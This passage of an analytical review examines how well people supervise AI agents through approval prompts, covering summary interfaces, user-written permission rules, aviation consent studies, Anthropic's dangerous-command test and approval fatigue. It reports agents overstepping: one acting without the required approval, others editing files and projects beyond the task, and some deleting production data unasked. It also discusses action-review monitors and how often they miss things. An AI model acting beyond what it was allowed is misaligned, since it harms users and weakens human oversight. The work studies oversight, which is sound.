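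People approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the linked version, a difference of 8.3 percentage points. After adjusting for the type of task, its length, the order of trials, and variation between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the linked version reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points. Given their model, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true effect lies between a reduction of 19.7 points and an increase of 3.8 points (the 95 per cent credible interval). The best guess is that the linked version helps, but it may make almost no difference or even slightly increase unsafe approvals.

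The study had only 20 people per interface, so its estimate is uncertain. Even if a different person had made each decision, the 8.3-point difference would have had a margin of error of about 11 points. Under the same generous assumption, a study would need roughly 450 unsafe requests per interface, nearly four times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size. The researchers also did not register their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

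The other comparisons between these two interfaces are also tentative. With the linked version, legitimate approvals were 1.7 points lower after adjustment (interval −10.9 to 7.5), comprehension was 5.1 points higher (−4.1 to 14.8), and workload was about the same. The clearest difference was that people decided about five seconds faster with the linked version, and that interval just excludes zero.

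The linked version did not help people catch violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where it might have seemed most useful. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with each interface, though that is too few decisions to settle whether the linked version helps. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one statement may be too compressed to explain how data passed through several files, and that a diagram or a step-by-step account might work better.

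### When the summary itself is wrong

Every consequence statement in the experiment was accurate. In a working product, software would have to write these statements and would sometimes make mistakes. Hossain and colleagues built software of this kind, a monitor that records the agent's actual actions and tracks which data the agent used to make each file. In a separate test without human reviewers, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and marked six as having too little evidence to judge. When the researchers removed part of the record, the share of cumulative violations it caught fell from 86 to 64 per cent.

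A summary that misses a violation could be worse than no summary. A careful reader of the log might notice the violation in the raw rows, but a confident summary that omitted it could persuade the same reader that there was nothing to look for. Hossain and colleagues warn that a wrong summary could cause the automation bias their design is meant to prevent. As safeguards, they link each claim to the recorded events and show where evidence is missing, but the links help only reviewers who open them. Their experiment did not test deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries on reviewers, and they call for a study that does.

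*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to worry. It found that a new display for reviewing finished work made people faster and more confident without meaningfully improving their accuracy.

### Letting people decide in advance

Even a clearer prompt interrupts the user. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents and found that the agents mostly left users to choose between frequent prompts and automatic review that users could barely see or control. Users could instead write general rules beforehand, such as never letting the agent spend money.

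In August 2026, Yan compared these three designs in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The study analysed data from 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. Each person supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant took 18 actions. Eleven, such as booking a ride to the airport, were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven, such as buying a lounge pass or reading the user's private messages, went beyond those tasks.

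One group of 34 people approved or denied every action. In a second group of 44, a model first allowed eight actions it judged to fit the request, and people decided on the remaining ten, which included all seven excessive ones. The third group, of 35, first chose whether the assistant should act automatically, ask first, or never act in each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and went ahead without a prompt.

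All three groups saw the same plain-language description of any action they had to decide on, with no indication of whether the task required it. Unlike the four-interface study, this one kept the wording constant and varied who made the decisions and when.

| Excessive action | Prompt for every action | Model-screened prompts | Prompts under users' own "ask" rules |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 31 of 31 (100%) |
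| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 19 of 31 (61.3%) |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 15 of 23 (65.2%) |
| Announce the trip publicly | 20.6% | 29.5% | 15 of 31 (48.4%) |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 19 of 31 (61.3%) |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 17 of 23 (73.9%) |
| **All prompts for excessive actions** | **40.3%** | **46.1%** | **133 of 199 (66.8%)** |

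Screening out harmless requests did not make people stricter with the rest. Seven of every ten prompts in the second group concerned an excessive action, yet that group approved slightly more of those actions than the group that answered all 18 prompts.

Users chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, so most of the rules only postponed the decision until a prompt appeared. Users then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were prompted about. Of the group's 245 excessive actions, 148 went ahead, and users had approved 133 of those when prompted.

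Not all of these approvals were mistakes. Most people in every group were happy for the assistant to call the airport, and they may have found it useful even though nobody had asked for it. Without that action, the approval rates are 32, 40 and 61 per cent, so the pattern remains. Some approvals also contradicted answers that participants had given about similar actions before the simulated day began. In the third group, participants approved 24 of the 56 prompts about kinds of action to which they had earlier answered "never".

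### How far to trust the 66.8 per cent

The first two groups answered prompts about all seven excessive actions. People in the third group received a prompt only if they had chosen "ask" for that kind of action. For private information, ten of the 35 chose "never" and two chose "allow", so only 23 decided whether the assistant could read their messages. The count therefore left out the ten people with the strongest objections. The 66.8 per cent describes only people who had chosen to be asked, so its difference from the other two rates is not the effect of a randomised treatment.

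The sorting cannot explain the whole gap, though. Even if everyone in the third group had received all seven prompts and refused every action that their rules handled automatically, they would have approved 133 of 245, or 54.3 per cent, compared with 40.3 per cent among people who answered a prompt for every action. If the groups were otherwise alike, the sorting accounts for less than half of the 26-point difference.

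We can be less certain than usual that the groups were alike. Yan first assigned people to the three designs at random, but later sent all new recruits to the group with its own rules to bring its size closer to the others. Nineteen of the 35 people in that group were recruited late, and they might have differed from the earlier arrivals. Yan repeated the main analysis with the original random sample as a check.

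That main analysis avoids the sorting problem by counting all seven excessive actions for everyone, whether or not a prompt appeared. People using their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of these actions than people who answered every prompt (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). In the original random sample, with only 16 people left in the rules group, the difference was 25.0 points (9.8 to 40.2). The difference between the rules group and the model-screened group was 14.5 points, which was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

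There is reasonable evidence that this design as a whole gave weaker protection than asking about everything, but the reason is unclear. The third group had rules to set up, fewer prompts and a different mix of requests, and any of these could have affected their answers. The prompts also concerned an imaginary trip, so no real money or messages were at stake.

The rules also added little convenience. They reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but once Yan included the time spent setting them, the total saving was about 13 seconds, with an interval from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost. Necessary actions mostly went ahead in all three designs.

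### Feeling in control

People in all three groups, including the one that let through the most excessive actions, reported feeling highly in control of the assistant, and their ratings did not differ reliably between designs. People who had chosen "ask" did have the final say each time, so they were in control in that sense, but the feeling was a poor measure of how well they had kept the assistant to its task.

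Products can also make users feel in control when they are not. When Michael and Roesner set Anthropic's Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", it sometimes went ahead without asking. In one case it created an email draft, and the browser's technical log recorded that no approval was required.

Yan's question about control was about supervising the assistant. Yan did not ask whether people believed the finished itinerary was right or the calendar entry had the correct time, so the study cannot show whether someone who had approved each step would have been less likely to check either one.

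## How often people approve wrong actions, and what repetition does

Aviation researchers studied this kind of supervision long before AI agents existed. Pilots of modern airliners give most of their instructions to computers that fly the aircraft, and then monitor them. In "management by consent", the automation proposes an action and waits for the pilot to agree, much as an agent waits at an approval prompt. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) tested how well pilots notice when they should refuse.

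### What the pilots missed

Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents while responding to air traffic control instructions. Each descent contained a different conflict, meaning a reason to refuse the automation's proposal or step in. Olson and Sarter (1999) had described two kinds of conflict in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*. In a goal conflict, the instruction itself is wrong. It may break another restriction on the flight or be impossible, such as an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is sound, but the automation does less than the pilot expects, does more, or carries it out in an unwanted way.

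The pilots often missed the conflict and let the automation go ahead, especially when they were short of time. They were particularly poor at spotting implementation conflicts, which they missed most often when the automation did more than they expected.

In *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, Olson (2001) describes how a 757's flight computer deletes the altitude limits stored for the descent when the pilot changes the landing runway. Its designers assumed that a new runway usually means landing from the opposite direction, which would make the old limits useless. But the limits still apply if the controller has only moved the aircraft to a parallel runway. Pilots often didn't notice the deletion, and a pilot who misses it in this situation will break one of the limits.

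According to Olson, this happens because pilots check for the changes they expect. A pilot who has just changed the runway looks for the new runway on the display. This check would catch the error if the automation had failed to enter the new runway. But when the automation enters it and also changes something else, the pilot sees the expected runway and has no reason to look at the altitudes. In one simulator study, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the right page still missed the error, which Olson blames on a cluttered layout of similar-looking numbers.

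People who supervise agents have the same problem. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it also changed others. Another found that an agent with full permission had created extra files and edited the project's documentation. The hospital researcher's script also did more than she expected, but it produced the drug comparison she wanted, so nothing prompted her to ask whether it had removed any patients.

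Time pressure makes such mistakes more likely because, according to research that Olson reviews, hurried people use less of the available information and tend to stick to one strategy. The evidence from other tasks is less clear. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, a 2025 experiment, participants used a facial recognition system to help them compare faces. They relied on the system more under time pressure, but they did not accept significantly more of its errors. When the system was wrong, their accuracy fell from that of their own first answers by 44 per cent under high time pressure and 31 per cent under low. The system made only two errors in each condition, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

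Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, reports that poor detection among the pilots was associated with high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automated systems. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if they had consented because they trusted the automation too much. A pilot who trusts the controller has less reason to question an instruction, but it is harder to see why distrusting the automation would make a pilot worse at catching its mistakes. The result is at least a reason not to assume that every bad approval comes from overtrust.

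The pilots flew only eight descents and met a conflict on each one, so a long run of harmless proposals during the experiment cannot explain why they missed so many conflicts. Years of flying with reliable automation might have made them less attentive beforehand.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic published a much larger coding study in August 2026, for which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

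Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The margin of error from chance alone is about 2 percentage points.

Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier that reviews actions in auto mode, which blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent. The published counts are enough to work out how often the two reviewers agreed:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
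| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | **937** | **116** | **1,053** |

If the testers and the classifier had both reviewed every command and either could stop it, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers added little because they caught only 5 per cent of the commands that the classifier allowed, compared with 15 per cent of those it blocked.

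This comparison is incomplete because Anthropic does not report how many harmless prompts the testers refused, or how many the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that an earlier version of the classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions in a sample of employees' work, and missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user asked for. The post also calls switching to the classifier "arguably a regression" for someone who already reviews every action carefully.

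The testers' 13.6 per cent is also hard to apply to ordinary work. They worked in an environment built for the study and had no code or data of their own to lose. The vendor recorded only whether they approved the command, so some may have noticed the danger and decided that it didn't matter there. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 82.2 per cent of practitioners said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. But the testers may have been more careful than usual because they knew someone was evaluating them.

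Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It published the study in the post announcing that auto mode would replace manual approval as the default, and a low score for people supports that decision. The study tested dangerous commands rather than wrong results.

People approved fewer bad requests in the other two experiments that counted them:

| Experiment | Reviewers | Bad requests | Bad requests approved | Good requests refused |
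|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 55.0% | 8.3% |
| Yan, prompt for every action | 34 people outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | 40.3% | 5.9% |
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | 1 per session | 86.4% | not reported |

The rarity of bad requests may explain part of the difference, since Anthropic's testers each saw only one. But the experiments also differed in the task, the people and what counted as a bad request. Yan counted every action beyond the assigned task as bad, even the call to the airport, whereas Anthropic used commands it considered clearly dangerous. The severity of Anthropic's requests should have made them the easiest to refuse.

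Some evidence also comes from real work. Anthropic examined coding sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade how much harm the agent did and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

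Manual approval therefore did not prevent all serious harm. But these figures cover only flagged sessions, which are presumably much worse than average, and users chose their own mode, so we can't attribute the gap to the mode. Some of the harmful actions may also have run under an earlier "always allow" rule, without anyone reading a prompt.

### Do people get worse as prompts repeat?

Testers in the Anthropic study refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. This looks like habituation, in which people respond less to a prompt the more often they see it.

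Habituation was a known problem in computer security before anyone applied the idea to agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* summarises earlier research finding that people can pay less attention to a security warning after seeing it repeatedly, and that the warning's appearance affects how they respond. Studies of Android phones also found that users paid limited attention to the permissions apps requested and often did not understand them. Approval prompts for agents share the features that made those warnings easy to ignore. They look alike, appear often and are usually harmless.

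The fall from 17 to 5 per cent is still weaker evidence of habituation than it seems. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures describe different people. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomised the command's position, how many testers saw it late, or whether people with long sessions differed from the rest. They could easily have differed, because someone who clicks "allow" without reading gets through more prompts in an hour than someone who reads each one. The least careful testers may therefore have been the most likely to reach their fiftieth prompt.

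Suppose careful testers refuse 32 per cent of dangerous commands and hasty ones refuse 2 per cent, and neither kind changes at all during the session. If half the people who see the command early are careful, the early refusal rate is

0.5 × 32% + 0.5 × 2% = 17%.

If only a tenth of the people who see it late are careful, the late rate is

0.1 × 32% + 0.9 × 2% = 5%.

These invented numbers reproduce Anthropic's result without any habituation. I would not expect selection to account for the whole fall, because the mix of people would have to change a lot, but it could account for some of it.

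The classifier blocked about the same share of commands however long the session had lasted, so the late commands were probably no harder to recognise than the early ones. Tiredness is still a possible alternative to habituation. A tired tester might miss any kind of problem, even in an unfamiliar prompt, and a break should help. A habituated tester has stopped responding to one familiar kind of prompt, so changing how the prompt looks should help.

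A better experiment would give every tester the same number of prompts and decide at random whether the dangerous one came early or late. The two groups would contain similar people, so the difference in how often they approved the dangerous prompt would measure the combined effect of everything testers did between the early and late positions. To separate habituation from tiredness, researchers could give some testers a break before the late dangerous prompt and show others that prompt in an unfamiliar design.

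### What a 97 per cent approval rate shows

Anthropic's figures for ordinary use seem to show the same pattern. The company first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97 per cent. It attributed this to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention, and said the high rate suggests that many users approve by reflex.

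An approval rate cannot show this by itself. Suppose that an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are bad, and consider three people who might review them:

| Reviewer | Bad requests refused (of 10) | Good requests refused (of 990) | Share of all requests approved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Catches every bad request, refuses 2% of good ones | 10 | 19.8 | 97.0% |
| Catches 13.6% of bad requests, refuses 2.9% of good ones | 1.4 | 28.7 | 97.0% |
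| Refuses 3% of requests at random | 0.3 | 29.7 | 97.0% |

A reviewer who catches everything and one who never reads a word have the same approval rate. The reason is that bad requests are so rare that the rate depends almost entirely on how people treat good ones:

*approval rate = 1 − b × c − (1 − b) × f,*

where *b* is the share of requests that are bad, *c* is the share of bad requests that the reviewer refuses, and *f* is the share of good requests that the reviewer refuses. If *b* is 1 per cent and the approval rate is 97 per cent, *c* can be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, and *f* has to change only from about 3 to 2 per cent to make up the difference.

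A high approval rate would be stronger evidence of wrong approvals if bad requests were common. A person who approves 97 of every 100 requests refuses only three, so if ten were bad, at least seven got through. Nobody has published the true share of bad requests in ordinary use, but it is probably well below 10 per cent. At Gusto, one of the companies using auto mode, the classifier blocked at least one action in about 10 per cent of sessions, and a single session can contain dozens of actions.

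The rise in the approval rate from 93 to 97 per cent is just as hard to interpret. The refusal rate fell by more than half, which could be because users became less careful, newer models made fewer bad requests, or the prompts that reached users changed. Many users were removing prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without asking, and nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to let the agent run any code. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. The approval rate covers only the prompts that were left, and we don't know whether users would have refused the removed ones more or less often.

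These settings are better evidence of impatience than the approval rate is. Someone who clicks "allow" may have read the command and found nothing wrong with it, but turning off every check means no longer reviewing commands one at a time.

Anthropic contrasts the 3 per cent of permission requests that users refuse with the 39 per cent of plans that they reject, and suggests that people scrutinise plans more. That may be true, but a plan contains many steps, and a single unwanted one is enough reason to send it back. Suppose a user objects to 3 per cent of steps, whether they appear in a plan or in separate prompts, and that her objections to different steps are independent. Her chance of rejecting a plan with 16 steps is

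1 − 0.97¹⁶ = 0.39.

She would reject 39 per cent of such plans and 3 per cent of single requests, so the two rates can differ thirteenfold even when she gives every step the same attention. This calculation does not explain Anthropic's figure. Real plans vary in length, and users may reject one because they dislike the whole approach. They may also reject a plan to ask for a revision before work starts, which is less disruptive than stopping an agent halfway through a task. Anthropic's figure does at least show that users do not accept everything an agent proposes.

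### Why people stop reading prompts

*Let the Agent Do It?* reports how people think they handle permission requests. The researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered detailed questions about permissions. Nearly half of those 107 said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skimmed them, and 20.6 per cent said they approved by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time.

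Some of the reasons interviewees gave fit habituation. One was concerned about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after a series of similar requests, and said there were too many to review. Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of using an agent to work faster.

Others described deadline pressure. One interviewee said that with three hours to deliver a piece of work, they would let the agent generate it, then test it and send it off without reading anything. Another often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to finish. Someone like this might read every prompt when they have more time, so showing fewer prompts would not necessarily solve the problem.

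People also read less when they think a mistake would do little harm. Several interviewees relaxed when the agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach, and one kept backups and used version control so they could undo mistakes. Two interviewees also watched the agent less closely after it had performed reliably several times, and 31.8 per cent of the survey respondents said they did the same.

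Reading less for these last two reasons can be sensible. Suppose it takes 15 seconds to read a prompt properly and one prompt in 1,000 is bad. Even if careful reading always catches the bad one, catching each one takes a little over four hours. That is well worth the time if the bad action would lose a customer database, but not if it would only mean spending ten minutes restoring a file. If experience shows that the agent makes only one bad request in 10,000, catching each one takes nearly 42 hours, so it makes sense to read only the prompts for actions that could do serious damage.

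The survey suggests that many people try to work this way. Of the respondents, 76.6 per cent said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 63.6 per cent said they looked harder at unexpected requests. But a person has to look at a request long enough to see what it is before deciding that it deserves attention, and someone who clicks through familiar prompts automatically may not do that.

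Most respondents said they would look harder at requests like Anthropic's dangerous commands, yet 86.4 per cent of the testers approved those commands. The simplest explanation is that people are less selective than they believe. But the testers were working in a disposable environment, so even an attentive tester might have decided that a command could do no harm. A study in which people had something of their own to lose would help show whether they approve dangerous commands because they aren't paying attention or because they see nothing at stake.

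The interviews and survey can't settle this because they rely on what people say about themselves. Seven in ten respondents said they paid close attention to permissions, but people who approve by habit may not remember the prompts they ignored. The researchers think the share who admitted becoming less careful is probably an underestimate. They recruited volunteers through their contacts and online communities, which may have attracted people with strong opinions about agents.

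People's reasons for approving actions matter when a system learns from their past choices. Such a system might treat a hundred approvals for sending files as evidence that the user wants files sent without being asked, even if the user approved them out of habit or because of a deadline. *Let the Agent Do It?* therefore recommends that developers not treat repeated approval as evidence of a lasting preference.

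A user who has approved 50 scripts without any damage has good reason to be confident that the agent's scripts rarely cause obvious damage. But unless she also checked the output, she has learned very little about whether any of the 50 produced the right answer.

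## Why approving a run might raise or lower trust in its result

The user who approved 50 harmless scripts may come to trust their answers without having checked any of them. Approving a run could raise a person's trust in its result in several ways, but it could also lower that trust. Each explanation is a series of causal steps and fails if any step is false. Researchers have tested some of these steps with AI agents and others only with older systems, such as forecasting formulas and cockpit aids.

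| Explanation | Link in the chain | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Approval prompts give people a feeling of control | Tested with agents, but only against other designs with prompts |
| Control | Some control over an imperfect system makes people readier to use it | Tested with other systems |
| Control | They then accept more wrong results | Conjectured |
| Plan | People trust a plausible plan even when it is flawed | Tested with agents |
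| Plan | They take a good plan as proof of good execution | Conjectured, though some agent users describe doing it |
| Commitment | Having consented makes people less willing to find fault | Conjectured |
| Recorded approval | Other people read the record as proof of checking and check less | Conjectured |
| Pause | Taking part in the run makes people more critical of the result | Tested with agents, not supported |
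| Visible mistakes | Seeing a system make mistakes makes people less willing to use it | Tested with other systems |
| Visible mistakes | Mistakes that show up in prompts have the same effect | Conjectured |
| Responsibility | People who feel accountable check more and make fewer errors | Tested with other systems, with mixed results |
| Responsibility | Approving an action makes people feel accountable for the result | Conjectured |

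### Having some control

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict 20 high-school students' percentile ranks on a maths test and paid them more for accurate predictions. Most participants first chose between using their own forecasts and those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, 32 per cent chose the model, compared with 76 per cent when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73 per cent when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

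A second experiment, with 816 people, suggests that the amount of control hardly matters. Forty-seven per cent chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 71 per cent when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 or up to 5 percentiles, and 68 per cent when they could adjust it by up to 2. An adjustment of two percentiles can only slightly reduce an average error of 17.5, so people seem to have wanted a say in the forecast more than the power to correct it. Clicking "allow" also gives people a little control, so it might make an agent more acceptable in the same way.

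In the third experiment, some participants had to use the model's figures unchanged for ten forecasts, while others could adjust them. Everyone then learned how large the errors had been and chose a method for ten more forecasts. Of those who had been able to adjust the figures, 30 per cent chose to use the model unchanged, compared with 12 per cent of the others. They also had more confidence in the model relative to their confidence in themselves. Part of the reason may be that the other group had never made forecasts of their own, so they had not found out how hard the task was.

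These results show greater reliance on the model, but not overtrust, because the model was more accurate than people's own judgement. In the second round, people who used only their own judgement were off by 24.5 percentiles on average, and those who used the unaltered model were off by 18.2. Researchers would have to give people the same control over a bad model to learn whether control makes them accept wrong results.

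Approving an action is also a different kind of control from adjusting a forecast, because participants in these experiments could change the answer itself. The hospital researcher can stop the script, but she can't move its estimate from 4 mmHg to 3. She might value a veto as much as participants valued a two-percentile adjustment, but the experiments didn't offer one. The effect does extend beyond statistical models. When Dietvorst and colleagues offered forecasts made by another person, letting participants adjust them raised the share who used them from 21 to 41 per cent.

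Approval prompts may well produce the feeling of control that this explanation depends on. People reported high control in all three of Yan's designs, including the one that blocked the fewest excessive actions. But every design included some prompts, so the study doesn't show how people would have felt with none.

### Control over a recommendation system

Two experiments in Rodriguez (2023), *“Good Enough” Agents*, seem more relevant to overtrust. In one, 526 people used a recommendation system to choose films. In the other, 529 people played a game in which three diners split a restaurant bill and each orders either a cheap hotdog or an expensive lobster. An automated adviser suggested what to order.

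Rodriguez varied three features of each system. Some people had more control and could filter and remove film recommendations, or tell the adviser how often they expected the other diners to copy their orders. Some received an explanation of each recommendation, and some received recommendations made less accurate by random errors. Everyone took the same test about films or the rules of the game before and after using the system. The table shows how much each change altered people's learning, compared with an accurate system that had no explanations and gave little or no control.

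| Change to the system | Films | Restaurant game |
|---|---:|---:|
| More control | −0.53 | −0.56 |
| Explanations | −0.30 | −0.46 |
| Less accurate recommendations | −0.39 | −0.48 |
| More control, less accurate recommendations | −0.35 | −0.51 |
| All three | −0.31 | −0.58 |

Rodriguez describes the effects as small, at most about half a question on the test. The effect of explanations alone in the film study could easily be due to chance. In the restaurant game, average scores rose from 73.5 to 77.3 per cent, so the negative numbers there mean that people learned less, not that they forgot.

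Rodriguez interprets the results to mean that control and explanations make a system seem capable, so people trust it too much and stop thinking for themselves. But the experiments did not measure trust or count how many bad recommendations people accepted. Overtrust also doesn't easily explain why less accurate recommendations by themselves reduced learning, since people have less reason to trust a system that keeps changing its advice.

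The film study's result has a simpler explanation. People with more control used the recommendations much more, and those recommendations reflected their tastes. Rodriguez suggests that a horror fan who sees mostly horror films might conclude that horror is the highest-rated genre. People can draw that kind of conclusion from a skewed sample without trusting the system too much.

How researchers describe a system may matter too. An earlier study used the same restaurant game but presented the adviser as a tool instead of an agent, and people learned equally well with every version. Because these were separate studies, something other than the description could explain the difference.

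### Judging the work by its plan

Someone who approves a plan has usually read it, and may assume that a sensible plan led to sensible work. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a review of research on human oversight, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) report that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. This finding comes from interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025, described in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026). Passi co-wrote both papers, so the review adds no independent support.

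The original evidence is modest. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe five of the 17 developers as judging an agent's work by its plan. The researchers did not compare the plans with the finished code or count the errors developers missed. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

The quotations are ambiguous as well. One developer didn't care what the agent did along the way and would "just look at the plan", but also said that only what the agent had done in the end mattered. Another wrote detailed specifications so that an agent could follow them without someone watching every step, and evidently expected it to keep to the plan, but may still have checked the result. Others were sceptical. One said that agents sometimes followed instructions and sometimes strayed from them, and another read and approved every line of code.

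Other research suggests that planning and checking often go together. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), which combined 13 field observations with a survey of 99 experienced developers, found that developers planned the work first and still validated what the agent produced. They may do both simply because they are careful.

The evidence is stronger that people trust flawed plans to begin with. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 people supervised an agent on everyday tasks such as exchanging currency, and said whether they trusted each plan to give a correct outcome. Most people trusted most plans, good or bad. Their answers matched the plan's quality only 3 to 27 per cent of the time, depending on the task and the group, on the three tasks where the agent's first plan was flawed, and 75 to 97 per cent of the time on the three where it was good. But these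 figures measure trust in the plan, not whether a good plan makes people overlook mistakes in carrying it out.

Such mistakes can happen even when the agent does everything it proposed. Suppose the hospital researcher approved a plan to calculate average blood pressure for each drug, compare the averages with a t-test and report the difference, and the agent did all of this. The plan did not mention patients with missing readings, so the agent did not violate it by dropping 20 of them. If the researcher later compares the report with the plan, she will find that the agent completed every step. This check would reveal a skipped t-test, but not a bad decision about something the plan left open.

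### Standing by an earlier decision

People often defend choices they have made, because finding fault with the outcome can mean admitting their own mistake. If the hospital researcher approved the script and then discovers that the analysis is wrong, she may feel she should have caught the problem earlier. She could avoid that discomfort by not checking the analysis closely.

The effect of commitment depends on what the user thinks she approved. If she thinks she let a script read a file, a faulty p-value doesn't reflect badly on her decision. If she approved a plan to treat every reading as a separate observation, she endorsed the method, and rejecting the result means changing her mind. Commitment should therefore be a bigger problem with plans than with single commands, and with errors of method than with mistakes that appeared only during the run.

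Yan's study doesn't show whether people who have consented to an action become reluctant to criticise its result. People who had written their own "ask" rules later approved more of the excessive actions that reached them, but an "ask" rule commits a person only to making a decision later. Writing rules also did little to hold people to their earlier views. The assistant's eventual actions matched rule writers' stated preferences no more closely than those of people whose prompts a model had screened. The estimated match was 3.3 percentage points worse for rule writers, with an interval from 10.8 points worse to 4.2 points better.

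### What other people read into an approval

An approval can also mislead people who had no part in it. Suppose the hospital keeps a log showing that the researcher approved `compare_groups.py`. A colleague who receives the blood-pressure analysis sees her name in the log, assumes she checked the analysis and reads it less carefully, even though the log shows only that she allowed the script to run.

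The loss could be larger than it seems. Suppose the colleague catches 60 per cent of wrong results when she checks them from scratch, but only 20 per cent when she thinks somebody else has already done so. If the researcher really had checked the analysis, and also caught 60 per cent of errors, the two of them would together catch

1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 68%,

assuming that they miss errors independently. If the researcher only allowed the script to run, she catches none, and the pair catch 20 per cent. The colleague would have done three times better without the log.

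These numbers are invented, and both the misunderstanding and its effect on checking are conjecture. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop*, Ruschemeier and Hondrich argue that automation bias can distort decisions in public administration that people supposedly control. Someone may be formally responsible for a decision while relying too heavily on a machine. This is a reason to doubt that a recorded approval reflects a real check, but it doesn't show that readers of the record are fooled, since a colleague who clicks through approval prompts all day may know how little an approval means.

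### When a pause makes people more critical

Stopping to approve a run might instead make people think harder. A prompt that names `readings.csv` could remind the hospital researcher that several patients missed appointments, and she might look for those patients when the results arrive. Without the prompt, she might have looked only at the final figure.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend building deliberate points of friction into agents for this reason, but they also warn that people do not easily switch from quick, automatic judgement to slow analysis mid-task. A pause gives the user time to think, but she can spend it thinking about how to get rid of the prompt. Even if she examines the command closely, she may be checking whether it would delete files or leak data, which won't help her notice that the statistical test is wrong.

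*Plan-Then-Execute* predicted that people who took part in a run would become more critical of its outcome, but its comparison with automatic execution did not support this. Participants could also correct the agent's actions, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of a pause.

### When mistakes lower trust

Approval prompts can reveal mistakes that would not appear in a finished report. An agent might ask to open a file that doesn't exist, then correct the name and ask again. A user who sees several such attempts may become suspicious of the final answer.

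People react strongly to errors by forecasting systems. Dietvorst and colleagues describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which most participants who knew nothing about an algorithm's performance chose its forecasts. After seeing it make mistakes, participants were much more likely to choose a person's forecasts, even when they had seen the algorithm outperform the person. They were less forgiving of the algorithm's errors than of people's larger errors.

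A similar reaction to agents would lower trust, but would not necessarily make it more accurate. A misspelled file name is weak evidence about whether the agent chose the right patients. Users might distrust a sound analysis because the agent made one clumsy request, and trust a nonsensical one because every request looked fine. Approving actions would make people better at judging results only if the mistakes they could see were a good guide to the ones they couldn't.

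People may also distrust a system and still follow it. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students performed simulated flight tasks, some with an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The students with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that their instruments were always right. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six instructions that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them.

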